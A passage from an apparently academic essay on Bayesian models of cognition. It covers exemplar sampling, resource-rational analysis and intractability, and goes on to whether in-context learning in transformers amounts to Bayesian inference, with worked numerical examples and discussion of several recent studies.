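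The task of predicting a film's total takings shows how such a model can approximate Bayesian inference. The figures here are invented.

1. The person remembers five films, which took $20 million, $50 million, $60 million, $100 million and $300 million. If memory is a fair sample of films, each size of total turns up in it about as often as the prior implies.
2. The person hears that a new film has taken $40 million so far, which rules out a total of $20 million. Each of the other remembered films receives a weight equal to its likelihood, 1/total. In millions, these weights are 0.02, 0.0167, 0.01 and 0.0033.
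3. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.05, turns them into shares of 40, 33, 20 and 7 per cent.
4. The person answers with the weighted median, $60 million.

In this example, the answer matches the Bayesian prediction for films, about 1.5 times the takings so far. The weighted average of the same memories would be $80 million, so the model still needs a response rule.

In general, if x is the new observation, hᵢ are the stored cases, and f(h) is the quantity the person wants to estimate, the weighted average is

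estimate = Σ f(hᵢ) × P(x | hᵢ) / Σ P(x | hᵢ)

Statisticians call this method importance sampling. The prior does not appear in the formula because common cases already occur more often in memory. As the number of stored cases grows, the estimate approaches the exact Bayesian average. Shi and colleagues simulated five kinds of task, including speech perception, everyday predictions and reconstruction from memory, and found that the model could often account for people's performance with only a few stored cases.

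This also clarifies the dispute over the everyday predictions. Under the MinK model, people answer with the smallest total they remember that is still possible. The more films a person remembers, the closer that answer gets to the $40 million the film has already taken, so MinK's predictions move away from the Bayesian answer as memory improves. MinK is therefore a real rival to the Bayesian account, whereas the exemplar model is a way of approximating Bayesian inference.

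The exemplar model meets Bowers and Davis's four conditions only if they are read loosely. It computes likelihoods and weighs several hypotheses, but it stores individual cases instead of a probability distribution, and it never explicitly multiplies a prior by a likelihood. A loose reading would also include many exemplar models that nobody had described as Bayesian. The Bayesian interpretation does add two testable claims, that memory is a fair sample of the environment and that the weights match the likelihood. If people remember hits better than flops, for example, their predictions should be too high.

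### Sampling and the cost of thinking

The choice of approximation can matter as much as the choice of prior. Anderson's model of categorisation groups objects so that knowing an object's group helps predict its unseen features. There are 115,975 ways to divide 10 objects into groups and more than 51 trillion ways to divide 20, so comparing them all is impractical. Anderson's procedure instead took the objects one at a time, put each into the most probable group and never moved it afterwards.

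In 2010 Adam Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro tried two other methods. Gibbs sampling goes through the objects repeatedly and reassigns each one at random, according to how probable each group is given where the others are. A particle filter keeps one or more complete groupings, called particles, and extends them as each new object arrives. They found that a particle filter with a single particle described people's judgments well in several existing data sets. Unlike the ideal solution, this filter also predicts that the order of the objects will matter, because an early mistake affects every later assignment.

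In *The Bayesian boom*, Hahn (2014) acknowledges that the variety of algorithms makes Anderson's model less clearly defined and harder to test, but denies that it makes the model unfalsifiable, because each algorithm gives specific predictions once researchers set its parameters. In one comparison, competing models predicted people's categories better than Anderson's did. Hahn also points out that sorting unlabelled objects need not be an inference problem, so people who depart from the model are not necessarily making a mistake.

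Sampling also suggests why people might stop short of the best answer. In the guessing task where a light appears on the left 70 per cent of the time, suppose a person who has learned this draws a few imagined outcomes and follows the majority. More samples make the guesses more accurate, but each one takes effort:

| Samples | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy minus 1 point per sample | Accuracy minus 2 points per sample |
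|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 61.4 | 58.4 | 55.4 |
| 5 | 63.5 | 58.5 | 53.5 |
| 7 | 65.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 |

If drawing each sample is as bad as losing one percentage point of accuracy, five samples are best. If it is as bad as losing two points, a single sample is best, which produces probability matching.

Falk Lieder and Griffiths call this approach resource-rational analysis. It identifies the best use of limited time and computing power, rather than the best answer when both are unlimited. They have applied it to anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence estimates. If people start from the number they have just heard and adjust it in small steps, they should stop once the gain in accuracy from another step no longer justifies the time and effort, which leaves the estimate too close to the starting number.

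This approach answers Jones and Love's charge because the model now includes an algorithm and its limits. It also lets the modeller choose how much time or effort a sample takes, so the explanation needs evidence for that choice from something other than the guesses. The approach also predicts that people will take more samples, and so guess left more often, when the stakes are higher.

### When approximation is also intractable

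Defenders of Bayesian models often admit that exact inference would take too long and suggest that people approximate it. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected that approximation does not remove this difficulty. They cited proofs from computer science that even approximating the kinds of inference many Bayesian models require can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

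An example shows why a rough answer can be as hard to find as an exact one. Take a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no facts and a list of clues, each of which rules out some combinations. No known method can quickly tell, for every such puzzle, whether any combination fits all the clues. Now imagine a lamp with two possible explanations, equally likely beforehand:

- Machine A picks a combination at random and lights the lamp only if it fits all the clues.
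- Machine B lights the lamp with a tiny fixed probability, 1/128 of the chance of picking any one combination.

The lamp is on. If no combination fits the clues, the posterior probability of machine A is zero. If at least one fits, it is at least 128/129, which is more than 0.99. Anyone who can tell whether the posterior is closer to 0 or to 1 has therefore solved the puzzle. Sampling doesn't help, because if only one combination fits, it would take about 10³⁰ random picks on average to find it. The exemplar model would have the same problem, since none of a person's few stored cases would be likely to fit.

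Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij do not conclude that people cannot use sampling. These results concern the hardest cases, and everyday problems may be much easier. If only 10 of the 100 facts are in doubt, for instance, there are 1,024 combinations to check. Kwisthout and colleagues recommend that modellers identify the features that make a problem tractable and show that the situations people face have them. The theory would then make the testable prediction that people do worse when those features are missing.

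A defender could reply that people need only a decent answer, not one provably close to the posterior. That may be true, but if the mind's procedure can end up far from the Bayesian answer, the Bayesian model no longer explains why people come close to that answer on some tasks.

### Evidence from the brain

Neuroscientists have also proposed ways that neurons could carry out Bayesian computations. In one influential theory, by Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget, the activity of a group of neurons represents a probability distribution, and stronger activity generally means greater certainty. Suppose one group responds to how wide an object looks and another to how wide it feels. If the neurons' activity varies from moment to moment in a certain way, adding the activity of the two groups has the same effect as multiplying the two likelihoods.

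Bowers and Davis called such analyses impressive but found little or no evidence that neurons behave this way. Griffiths and the other defenders called this conclusion "remarkably assertive". Bowers and Davis replied by quoting two leading supporters, David Knill and Pouget, who wrote in 2004 that the neural data were "almost non-existent". They also quoted a 2011 review that reached a similar view.

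The two sides also disagreed about what the theory claims. The defenders said the central question is whether neurons represent single values or probability distributions. Bowers and Davis replied that if representing a distribution means only that a pattern of graded activity influences later processing, nobody denies that neurons do this, and almost any theory of the brain would count as Bayesian.

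Later work tested the more specific claim that the brain represents uncertainty. In 2015 Ruben van Bergen, Janneke Jehee and others used brain scans to estimate the uncertainty in how people's visual cortex represented the orientation of a pattern. People seemed to take this uncertainty into account in their judgments. This is better evidence than a general similarity between people's behaviour and an ideal observer's, but representing uncertainty is only part of Bayesian inference. The study does not show that the brain stores a prior and combines it with a likelihood.

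*The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) makes a related objection to the behavioural evidence. People often combine sight and touch by giving more weight to the more reliable sense, as an ideal observer would. Such results often fit several theories and do not show how neurons produce the behaviour.

### How mechanism changes what a model means

A theory of mechanism can also change what a Bayesian model implies about people's beliefs. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2026) make this point in the title of their paper, *Considering psychological mechanisms can change the interpretation of Bayesian models*. Suppose that 100 children share the same beliefs about the color of a hidden block, and 78 say it is red and 22 say it is blue. If each child draws one sample from the posterior, they give red a probability of about 0.78. If each draws three samples and gives the majority color among them, that probability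 is only about 0.70.

If every child instead chooses the more probable colour, the children cannot all have the same beliefs. In that case, 78 of them think red is more likely and 22 think blue is, and we cannot tell from their answers how confident any of them are. The prior that a modeller estimates from these answers therefore depends on which mechanism the modeller assumes. Asking each child the same question several times would help to distinguish the two mechanisms, because children who sample should sometimes change their answer. There would need to be enough delay or distraction between questions that the children do not just repeat themselves.

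## The Bayesian account of in-context learning

A psychologist who infers children's beliefs from the colours they name has to assume what the children are trying to do and how they turn a belief into an answer. A researcher who studies a language model needs neither assumption, because the model's developers chose its training objective and its output is already a probability for every possible next token. The best reason to think of in-context learning as Bayesian inference is a short mathematical argument that leads from the training objective to Bayes' rule.

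### From training loss to Bayes' rule

For each token of the training text, the network has a loss:

loss = −log₂ (the probability it gave to the token that came next).

A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/8 costs three. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Let P be the true distribution of the next token, given everything before it, and let Q be the network's forecast. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

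expected loss of Q = expected loss of P + D(P‖Q).

The second part, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(P/Q) over tokens drawn from P. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, so the true distribution has a lower expected loss than any other forecast.

Bayes' rule enters through the assumption that each document comes from a latent task. The true distribution is then a mixture:

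P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(task | text so far) × P(next token | task, text so far),

with the sum running over all tasks. This is the posterior predictive. A network with the lowest possible expected loss therefore makes the same forecasts as an ideal Bayesian who knows how common each task is and what text it produces. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out this argument a year before GPT-3, for networks that researchers deliberately train on many tasks.

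Suppose that a training set contains 9,000 documents from task A and 1,000 from task B, so B has a prior of 0.1. Every document is a list of yes-or-no answers. An answer is yes with probability 0.4 under A and 0.8 under B, which makes each yes twice as likely under B. On average, 576 of the A documents (9,000 × 0.4³) and 512 of the B documents (1,000 × 0.8³) start with three yeses. For a prompt of three yeses, the posterior probability of B is therefore 512/1,088, or 0.47. After n yeses it is

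0.1 × 2ⁿ / (0.1 × 2ⁿ + 0.9),

which gives 0.64 after four and 0.93 after seven.

The network gets no label showing which task a document came from. Among the 1,088 documents that start with three yeses, the fourth answer is yes in about 640, so the forecast with the lowest loss is 640/1,088, or 0.59. The Bayesian average over the two tasks gives the same number (0.53 × 0.4 + 0.47 × 0.8). This forecast has an expected loss of 0.98 bits, compared with 1.08 for forecasting 0.4, as if the task were certainly A, and 1.15 for forecasting 0.8, as if it were certainly B. The best forecast for yes rises from 0.44 with an empty prompt to 0.77 after seven yeses, with no change to the network's weights.

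Ortega and colleagues call the training data Bayes-filtered because their frequencies already reflect the posterior. The network only has to reproduce those frequencies. *TabMosaic* (2026) states that the model "marginalizes the latent task rather than inferring it explicitly", meaning it averages over the possible tasks without having to identify one.

The mixture assumption is weak because a theorist can describe any body of text as a mixture, even by calling all of it a single task. In that case, the posterior never changes and explains nothing. The account predicts how a model will learn from its prompt only once someone specifies the tasks and how common they are. For language models, *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that researchers neither know nor control this latent task variable.

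### Prompts that don't look like documents

Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). They had to deal with the fact that prompts often look unlike the training text, a difficulty that the derivation obscures. For example, a biography might go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, but a prompt that describes Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then names Marie Curie, goes from each nationality to another name.

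In Xie and colleagues' theory, each document has a latent concept, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model. Such a model moves at random through hidden states, such as "name" or "nationality", and each state produces a token. They assume that the language model reproduces the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of those that generated the training text. They also assume that the separator between examples, such as a line break, is not much more likely under one concept than another.

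Each example then supplies evidence for the right concept, while each unnatural jump may supply evidence against it. Xie and colleagues prove that if the evidence from an example always outweighs the strongest evidence a jump can supply against the right concept, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. For instance, if an example favours the right concept by three bits on average and a jump counts against it by at most two, a typical example still at least doubles the odds, as each yes does in the two-task case. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per jump.

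To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all, from five concepts. Networks trained on this text became more accurate as the prompt's examples grew longer and more numerous. When the training text came from only one concept, extra examples no longer helped, so the mixture of concepts mattered. Variety alone was not enough, since in-context learning also failed after training on random text that contained every possible transition between tokens.

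The experiment also shows how much the theory depends on an exact fit. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 long examples in the prompt, the largest transformer was right 85 per cent of the time. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, was right 96 per cent of the time, although its loss on new text like the training data was slightly higher (1.35 against 1.33). Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models. More generally, training averages the loss over ordinary documents, so it does little to make a network handle unusual prompts well. If only one context in a million resembles such a prompt, an extra bit of loss on those contexts raises the average by a millionth of a bit.

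For real language models, the Stanford AI Lab post reports evidence from 12 models and 26 datasets. Replacing the correct answers in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences, or the answers with unrelated words, reduced it by up to 16 percentage points. On the Bayesian account, the pairing of inputs and answers is only one clue to a task that the model has already learned. However, the post also describes GPT-3 learning an unnatural task, such as matching sports to animals, in which the pairing did matter. The account can accommodate both results, but it would be more convincing if it predicted when the pairing matters.

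### A proof and its conditions

In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) prove how close a simplified transformer gets to the Bayesian answer after a limited amount of training, rather than assuming an exact fit. In their regression problem, each example pairs an input with a noisy numerical output, and the transformer must estimate the output for a new input. A random process first picks one of a finite number of task types, such as linear functions, and then a particular function of that type.

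They measure squared error instead of log loss, which makes the posterior mean the best answer. The average error then has two parts:

average error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

For example, suppose the correct value is equally likely to be 4 or 8 after a few examples. The Bayesian answer is 6, and its expected squared error is the variance, 4. A network that answers 7 has an expected squared error of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and the extra 1 is its Bayes gap. Better training can shrink the gap, but only more examples in the prompt can reduce the variance.

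This identity does not show that any network is Bayesian, because it holds for every predictor, including one that always answers zero. The more informative result is an upper limit on the gap. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Wakayama and Suzuki show that the gap is at most

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where N is the number of training prompts, p is their length and m is the number of features the network computes from each example. The number d counts the values in one input-output pair, and α measures how smoothly the Bayesian answer changes with the examples. More features reduce the first term but increase the second, so a larger network needs more data to benefit.

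The proof of this limit assumes bounded functions, independent inputs and training that finds the network weights with the lowest error on the training prompts. It covers only networks with uniform attention, which give every example in the prompt equal weight, whereas ordinary transformers weight examples by their content. Wakayama and Suzuki therefore trained a network with the design of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, on a mixture of linear and non-linear problems. Its gap generally shrank with more and longer training prompts, and it often needed only about three examples to identify the type of problem. The word "provably" in the title applies to a simplified network and a known mixture of regression problems, but the experiments suggest that ordinary transformers behave similarly on such problems.

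### A known objective and an inferred function

Defenders of Bayesian models of the mind argue that psychologists need an idea of what a mental process is for. With a language model, researchers can start from the objective its developers gave it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, use this objective to apply Anderson's rational analysis to language models. They treat the training task as the system's goal, the training text as its environment, and the network's design as its computational limits.

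Biologists usually have to infer a function from indirect evidence. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds and have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored seeds. This suggests that the nutcrackers' memory is for finding their seeds, but the two species may differ in other relevant ways. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, could change the training text while keeping the same kind of network, and when they did, in-context learning disappeared. Researchers can't rerun human evolution in a different environment to see whether some way of reasoning disappears.

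Knowing the training objective also helps to predict errors. McCoy and colleagues expected a text predictor to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, even when the rare tasks are no harder. For example, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places appears in internet text over 100 times as often as one that shifts each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something "not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was written in the common cipher, but decoded the rare-cipher version as a fluent sentence about being unprepared for the apocalypse.

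The derivation describes an ideal predictor, but it does not show how closely a trained network matches that ideal. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, say that a network will match it if the network is flexible enough to represent it and training fully converges. They expect improved language models to come closer, but warn that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs may prevent the models from behaving like ideal Bayesians.

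Feder and Urbanke compared transformers with an ideal Bayesian predictor on sequences in which each of 16 symbols stood for a hidden pair of values. They measured excess loss, in bits per token, relative to a predictor that knew the source exactly. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal Bayesian had an excess loss of 0.038. Two-layer transformers had about 0.14, slightly worse than an ideal predictor that ignored the pairs (0.124). Eight-layer transformers with more training had 0.040. All these networks had the same objective, so the objective alone cannot explain why only the larger ones came close to the ideal.

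Another difficulty is that the derivation concerns the expected loss over all the text a source could produce, but developers train on a finite sample. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) points out that a network minimizes its loss on a sample by matching the sample's own distribution, if it can represent that distribution. A network that reached this minimum would assign zero probability to any document outside its training text.

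A similar conflict arises when the number of training tasks is finite. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on draws from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mixture of balls. The best strategy on this data is to assume that every new sequence comes from one of those urns. But when there were many urns, the transformers behaved as if any mixture were possible, which made them better on new urns and worse on the training distribution. The researchers explain this by assuming that training favors simple strategies as well as low loss. Their explanation is still Bayesian, but it does not follow from the training objective alone.

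Developers also usually train chatbots further to follow instructions. McCoy and colleagues leave this second phase out of their analysis because they assume that the much longer first phase does more to shape a model. The second phase has a different objective, so the derivation applies most directly to a model that has not yet gone through it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, even for text prediction, researchers fail to predict many abilities from the objective, training data and network design.

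Evolution, like training, does not always optimise, so a gap between function and performance can occur in minds as well as networks. In networks, researchers can measure the gap when they know what process generated the data. But when psychologists find that people depart from a Bayesian model, they often cannot tell whether people are solving the problem badly or solving a different problem.

### Matching outputs and claiming a process

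Researchers who call in-context learning Bayesian make different claims. Some say only that a network's outputs match an ideal forecast, which is close to the methodological position in the debate about minds. Wurgaft and colleagues predict outputs without access to the network's weights, and Wakayama and Suzuki's theorems concern only errors. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to large models by defining their outputs as the result of inference over latent concepts, which also describes outputs. Feder and Urbanke state that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

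Others also make claims about what happens inside trained systems. Ortega and colleagues say that these systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model, but add that the systems' memory tracks the past information that matters for the forecast. In the yes-or-no example, this is the number of yeses and noes. Xie and colleagues prove a theorem about probability distributions, but they also say that a language model must infer a document's concept to continue the text coherently.

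The derivation does not justify that "must". In the yes-or-no example, a table with the best forecast for each pair of counts would achieve the lowest possible loss without representing either task. No table could cover every prompt in ordinary language, so a language model has to compute its forecasts, but the derivation does not specify how. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) argues similarly that a person's correct posterior predictions alone do not show how they acquired an idea or whether they believe it. Wu also notes that Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum did not present the numerical implementation of their category-learning model as a psychological processing algorithm.

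Researchers can still learn more from a model's outputs than a single forecast shows. A forecast of 0.5 for heads is correct both for a coin known to have a bias of 0.5 and for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, but the probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 in the first case and 0.34 in the second. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use longer continuations to distinguish such cases. They trained a transformer on coins of every bias, gave it a sequence of 5 ones and 27 zeros, and had it continue the sequence many times. The share of ones varied across the completed sequences, and its distribution closely matched the correct posterior.

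Aswadi and colleagues conclude that the network encodes the prior from its training and updates it by Bayes' rule. The evidence supports this well as a description of how the network's forecasts relate to one another. But the method uses only the tokens the network generates. A program that sets the probability of the next toss being a one to (ones so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2) would pass the same test, even though it stores only two counts and no distribution over biases.

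## Whether a language model's prior can be fixed in advance

The program that stores two counts makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian whose prior treats every coin bias as equally likely. A critic of Bayesian models would ask whether a theorist could also find a prior that matches any other program's forecasts. If so, we would learn nothing about a language model's forecasts by calling them Bayesian. That depends on which hypotheses the theorist allows and whether anything besides the forecasts limits the choice of prior.

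### A proof about human reading

A recent proof makes this worry precise for a theory of how people read. It concerns human reading times and has nothing directly to do with in-context learning, but the logic carries over. According to surprisal theory, a word takes more effort to process when it is less expected. The surprisal of a word is the loss that a language model has on it in its context. The theory states that

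difficulty = a × surprisal + baseline,

where a is a positive constant and the baseline can vary with the context. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that for practically any pattern of difficulty, some language model makes this equation true.

The proof constructs the language model from the difficulties. In each context, it gives every possible next word a probability proportional to 2^(−difficulty). Suppose three words could come next, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Dividing by their sum, 7/8, gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and so surprisals of 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits. Each surprisal is 0.19 below the difficulty, so the equation holds with a = 1 and a baseline of 0.19. If readers had found the third word easiest and the first hardest, the same method would have reversed the probabilities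 and fitted equally well. For the result to be a proper language model, its sentences have to end. They will if the difficulty of finishing a sentence stays below some limit, a condition Cotterell considers realistic.

Cotterell argues that for two decades most researchers assumed that the right language model is the one that best describes the text people write. This assumption made the theory testable, because researchers can estimate such a model without measuring reading times. It also implies that better models of text should predict reading times better. In 2023 Oh and Schuler reported that this holds only up to a certain model size, beyond which larger transformers predict text better but reading times worse. Other researchers have since trained language models on the reading times themselves, but the proof guarantees that some model will fit those.

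Cotterell proposes choosing the language model on independent grounds, such as limits on working memory that psychologists have measured in other tasks. Biologists faced a similar problem with "survival of the fittest", which is true by definition if the fittest are those that leave the most offspring, but is a substantive claim if fitness is a tendency to survive and reproduce that comes from an organism's build and behaviour. A defender of surprisal theory might say that readers are rational within limits, and that those limits explain why the best models of text fit reading times worse. Cotterell welcomes this reply as long as the defender specifies the limits beforehand, since otherwise they become the new free parameter. Bowers and Davis asked the same of Bayesian models of the mind.

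### What a coin predictor rules out

A similar construction applies to any system that makes forecasts. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) reviews a theorem that a forecast for every possible past defines exactly one probability distribution over whole sequences. If a theorist makes that distribution the only hypothesis, every consistent predictor is Bayesian, and calling a predictor Bayesian is as uninformative as calling all text a single task.

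The claim gains content when the theorist restricts the hypotheses. One natural restriction is that all the tosses come from one coin of unknown bias. The sequence is then exchangeable, meaning its probability does not depend on the order of the tosses. In 1931, Bruno de Finetti proved the converse for sequences that could go on forever. As *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) puts it, an exchangeable sequence of two-valued outcomes is equivalent to tossing a coin whose weight comes from some distribution. That distribution is the prior, and it is unique.

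Consider a predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.8 after one head. If it is exchangeable and its prior treats heads and tails alike, these two numbers fix the forecast after two heads:

1. Two heads in a row have probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. By symmetry, so do two tails. That leaves 0.1 for heads then tails (HT) and 0.1 for tails then heads.
2. HT continues as either HTH or HTT. HTH is as probable as HHT, because order does not matter. HTT is also as probable as HHT, because swapping heads and tails turns it into THH, which is HHT in another order. Each therefore has probability 0.05.
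3. HHH has the rest of the probability of two heads, 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. The forecast for a third head is 0.35/0.4 = 0.875.

A predictor that forecasts 0.85 or 0.9 is not Bayesian in this sense, whatever its prior. But this conclusion depends on the assumption of symmetry, because without it any forecast from 0.8 to 0.95 fits some prior. A forecast of 0.8 fits a prior in which the coin either never lands heads (probability 0.375) or has a bias of 0.8. A forecast of 0.95 fits one in which the coin either always lands heads (probability 0.375) or has a bias of 0.2. Even with symmetry, the forecast after three heads can be anything from about 0.89 to 0.93.

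Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 before any tosses and 0.4 after one head. No prior over coin biases produces this drop, because a head always shifts probability towards coins that favour heads. A theorist can still describe the predictor as Bayesian by using richer hypotheses. If each toss has a 0.6 chance of differing from the previous one, 0.4 is the right forecast. It is also the chance of drawing a second white ball, without replacement, from an urn that started with three white and three black. Either hypothesis might sensibly describe a real process, but if the theorist adopts it only because the predictor gave 0.4, the match is no evidence that the predictor is Bayesian.

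### Rules from training and new rules

Researchers have argued about whether a transformer's prior can be fixed in advance. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear rules with eight coefficients. Each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples of one rule, and the transformer had to predict the next output. The researchers first drew a fixed set of rules from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then used only those rules in training.

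They compared the networks with two ideal forecasters. One gives prior probability only to the rules in the training set and achieves the lowest possible training error. The other uses the whole Gaussian distribution as its prior and is best for new rules. It makes the same forecasts as ridge regression, a standard statistical method that pulls estimates slightly towards zero.

Suppose there is only one coefficient, the training rules are y = x and y = 3x, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and a prompt contains 16 examples with x = 1 and an average y of 2.2. The first forecaster allows only slopes of 1 and 3. Because 2.2 is closer to 3, it assigns almost all probability to the second rule and predicts 3, while ridge regression predicts 2.17. More examples from the same new rule would push the first forecaster's probability for y = 3x even closer to 1, although that rule is wrong.

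With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the first forecaster. With more rules, they became more like ridge regression and did much better on new rules than the first forecaster, but had a higher training error. Further training made the transformers less like ridge regression if the number of rules was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like it if the number was above.

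Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour of the networks trained on many rules non-Bayesian, by which they meant relative to the training rules, since ridge regression is itself the Bayesian answer for a Gaussian prior. They also tested the idea that the network remembers the training rules only roughly. They replaced each rule in the first forecaster's prior with a small cloud of similar rules and chose the cloud size that worked best on new rules. The transformers still did better than this modified forecaster, so at least one plausible change of prior failed to account for their behaviour.

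### A prior that favours simple strategies

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They call the first forecaster the memorizing predictor, M, and the second the generalizing predictor, G. In their model, training is itself a kind of Bayesian inference about which of the two to use, and the network's output is a mixture:

output = w × M + (1 − w) × G, with w = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

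The weight w is the posterior probability of memorizing. It depends on

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much memorizing lowers the average loss on training sequences. The first term is therefore the evidence for memorizing. The second is the prior's penalty for complexity, where K_M and K_G are the sizes of the two predictors in bits. To estimate these sizes, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a computer program, together with any table it needed, such as the contents of every training urn. They compressed the result with four standard methods and used the size of the smallest file.

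The other three numbers come from fitting the formula to the transformers' outputs. A larger α means that additional training adds less evidence, β controls how steeply the penalty rises with size, and γ sets the scale of the evidence.

As an invented example of how the terms trade off, suppose α is 0.5, γ × ΔL is 0.1, and the complexity penalty is 10, so that η = 0.1 × √N − 10. After 2,500 steps, η is −5 and the weight on memorizing is less than 0.01. The two predictors have equal weight after 10,000 steps, and the weight on memorizing is above 0.99 after 22,500. The network generalizes first because G is simpler, then memorizes once M's better fit to the training data outweighs the complexity penalty.

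Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on urns, linear regression and a classification task. They varied sequence length, problem dimension and network width, which gave 72 combinations with 11 training runs each. For each combination, they fitted the three parameters on 80 per cent of the grid of training lengths and numbers of tasks, and kept the rest for validation. Averaged over all combinations, R² for regression was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match, rank correlation for the urns was also 0.97, and agreement in classification was 0.92. An earlier method estimated the mixing weight separately at every point, which for many of these combinations would require more than 900 fitted numbers instead of three.

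The formula also led to new predictions. The two predictors have equal weight when η is zero, so the time at which memorizing takes over is

N* = (complexity penalty / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

In the example, this time quadruples from 10,000 steps to 40,000 when the penalty doubles. Adding tasks makes the memorizing predictor's table longer and can also shrink its advantage in loss, so the time should grow faster than the number of tasks. The urn experiments confirmed this, in runs of up to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The last two transitions deviated from the predicted curve, which the researchers attribute to gradually lowering the learning rate. They also correctly predicted that behaviour would change most abruptly where the two predictors have equal weight.

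### Fitted or constrained

In one respect this is a Type 2 answer, which Bowers and Davis condemned, because Wurgaft and colleagues look for assumptions that make the networks' higher training error rational. They chose the two predictors partly because they had observed that transformers behave like these predictors.

The simplicity prior isn't fixed in advance either. Algorithmic information theory suggests a prior of 2^(−K), with no β, but this penalized complexity far too heavily to match the networks. The appendix describes a more troubling adjustment, in which the researchers multiplied the generalizing predictor's size by five in only three of the classification conditions. They did this because the two predictors compressed to about the same size in those conditions, yet the transformers memorized small sets of items as if memorizing were much simpler. They report the adjustment openly,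 but it fits the prior to the data as clearly as a rising prior for the speed illusion would.

The model also does not apply at the start of training. The researchers chose the point where it begins to apply using a rule of thumb about how well any mixture of M and G could match the network. The formula implies that transformers should eventually memorize the tasks fully, but some trained at a constant learning rate levelled off before they did.

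Still, the model could have failed in ways that many of the older Bayesian models could not. The priors inside M and G come from the experiment, because the researchers chose the training tasks and the distribution behind them. The outputs have to lie between those of M and G. When memorizing gives the lower training loss, its weight can only rise as training continues, so the formula could not fit a network that memorized first and generalized later, whatever the values of its three parameters. This is a properly constrained model of when a transformer switches between two known strategies. It is weaker evidence that the switch is rational, because the researchers adjusted the part of the prior that explains the timing.

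Wurgaft and colleagues could have fixed more of the prior in advance. They fitted α, which in the theory is the exponent that describes how the loss falls during training, to the network's predictions. They could instead have estimated α from the loss curve, without looking at which strategy the network uses. They also found that β falls exponentially as the network gets wider. A stricter test would estimate that trend from narrow networks and use it to predict when a wide one will memorize.

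The two groups disagree about the facts as well as the label. Raventós and colleagues found that beyond a threshold number of training tasks, more training made a network more like ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have refuted this, because their networks kept moving towards memorizing relative to generalizing. But their examples use 256 and 512 tasks. Even the smaller of Raventós and colleagues' two networks had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so they too would expect a network trained on 256 or 512 to favour memorizing. In the same examples, Wurgaft and colleagues' networks were getting closer to both the memorizing and the generalizing predictor, which is compatible with the original observation. The studies used different networks and amounts of noise, so the thresholds may differ too, but the refutation is not yet convincing.

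### Other accounts of the same switch

A rival theory explains the switch without treating training as Bayesian inference. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, analysed kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features of its input and never learns new ones. They broke the memorizing predictor for the linear-regression task into a sum of simple and more complicated polynomials. Kernel regression needs less data to learn the simple ones, so it acquires the parts in order:

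1. It learns the average of the training rules and predicts from that.
2. It learns a term that multiplies each example's input by its output and adds up the results. This gives a rough estimate of the rule behind the prompt, whether or not the rule is new, and comes close to ridge regression.
3. It learns terms that reflect finer details of the training set. These pull the estimate towards the nearest training rule.

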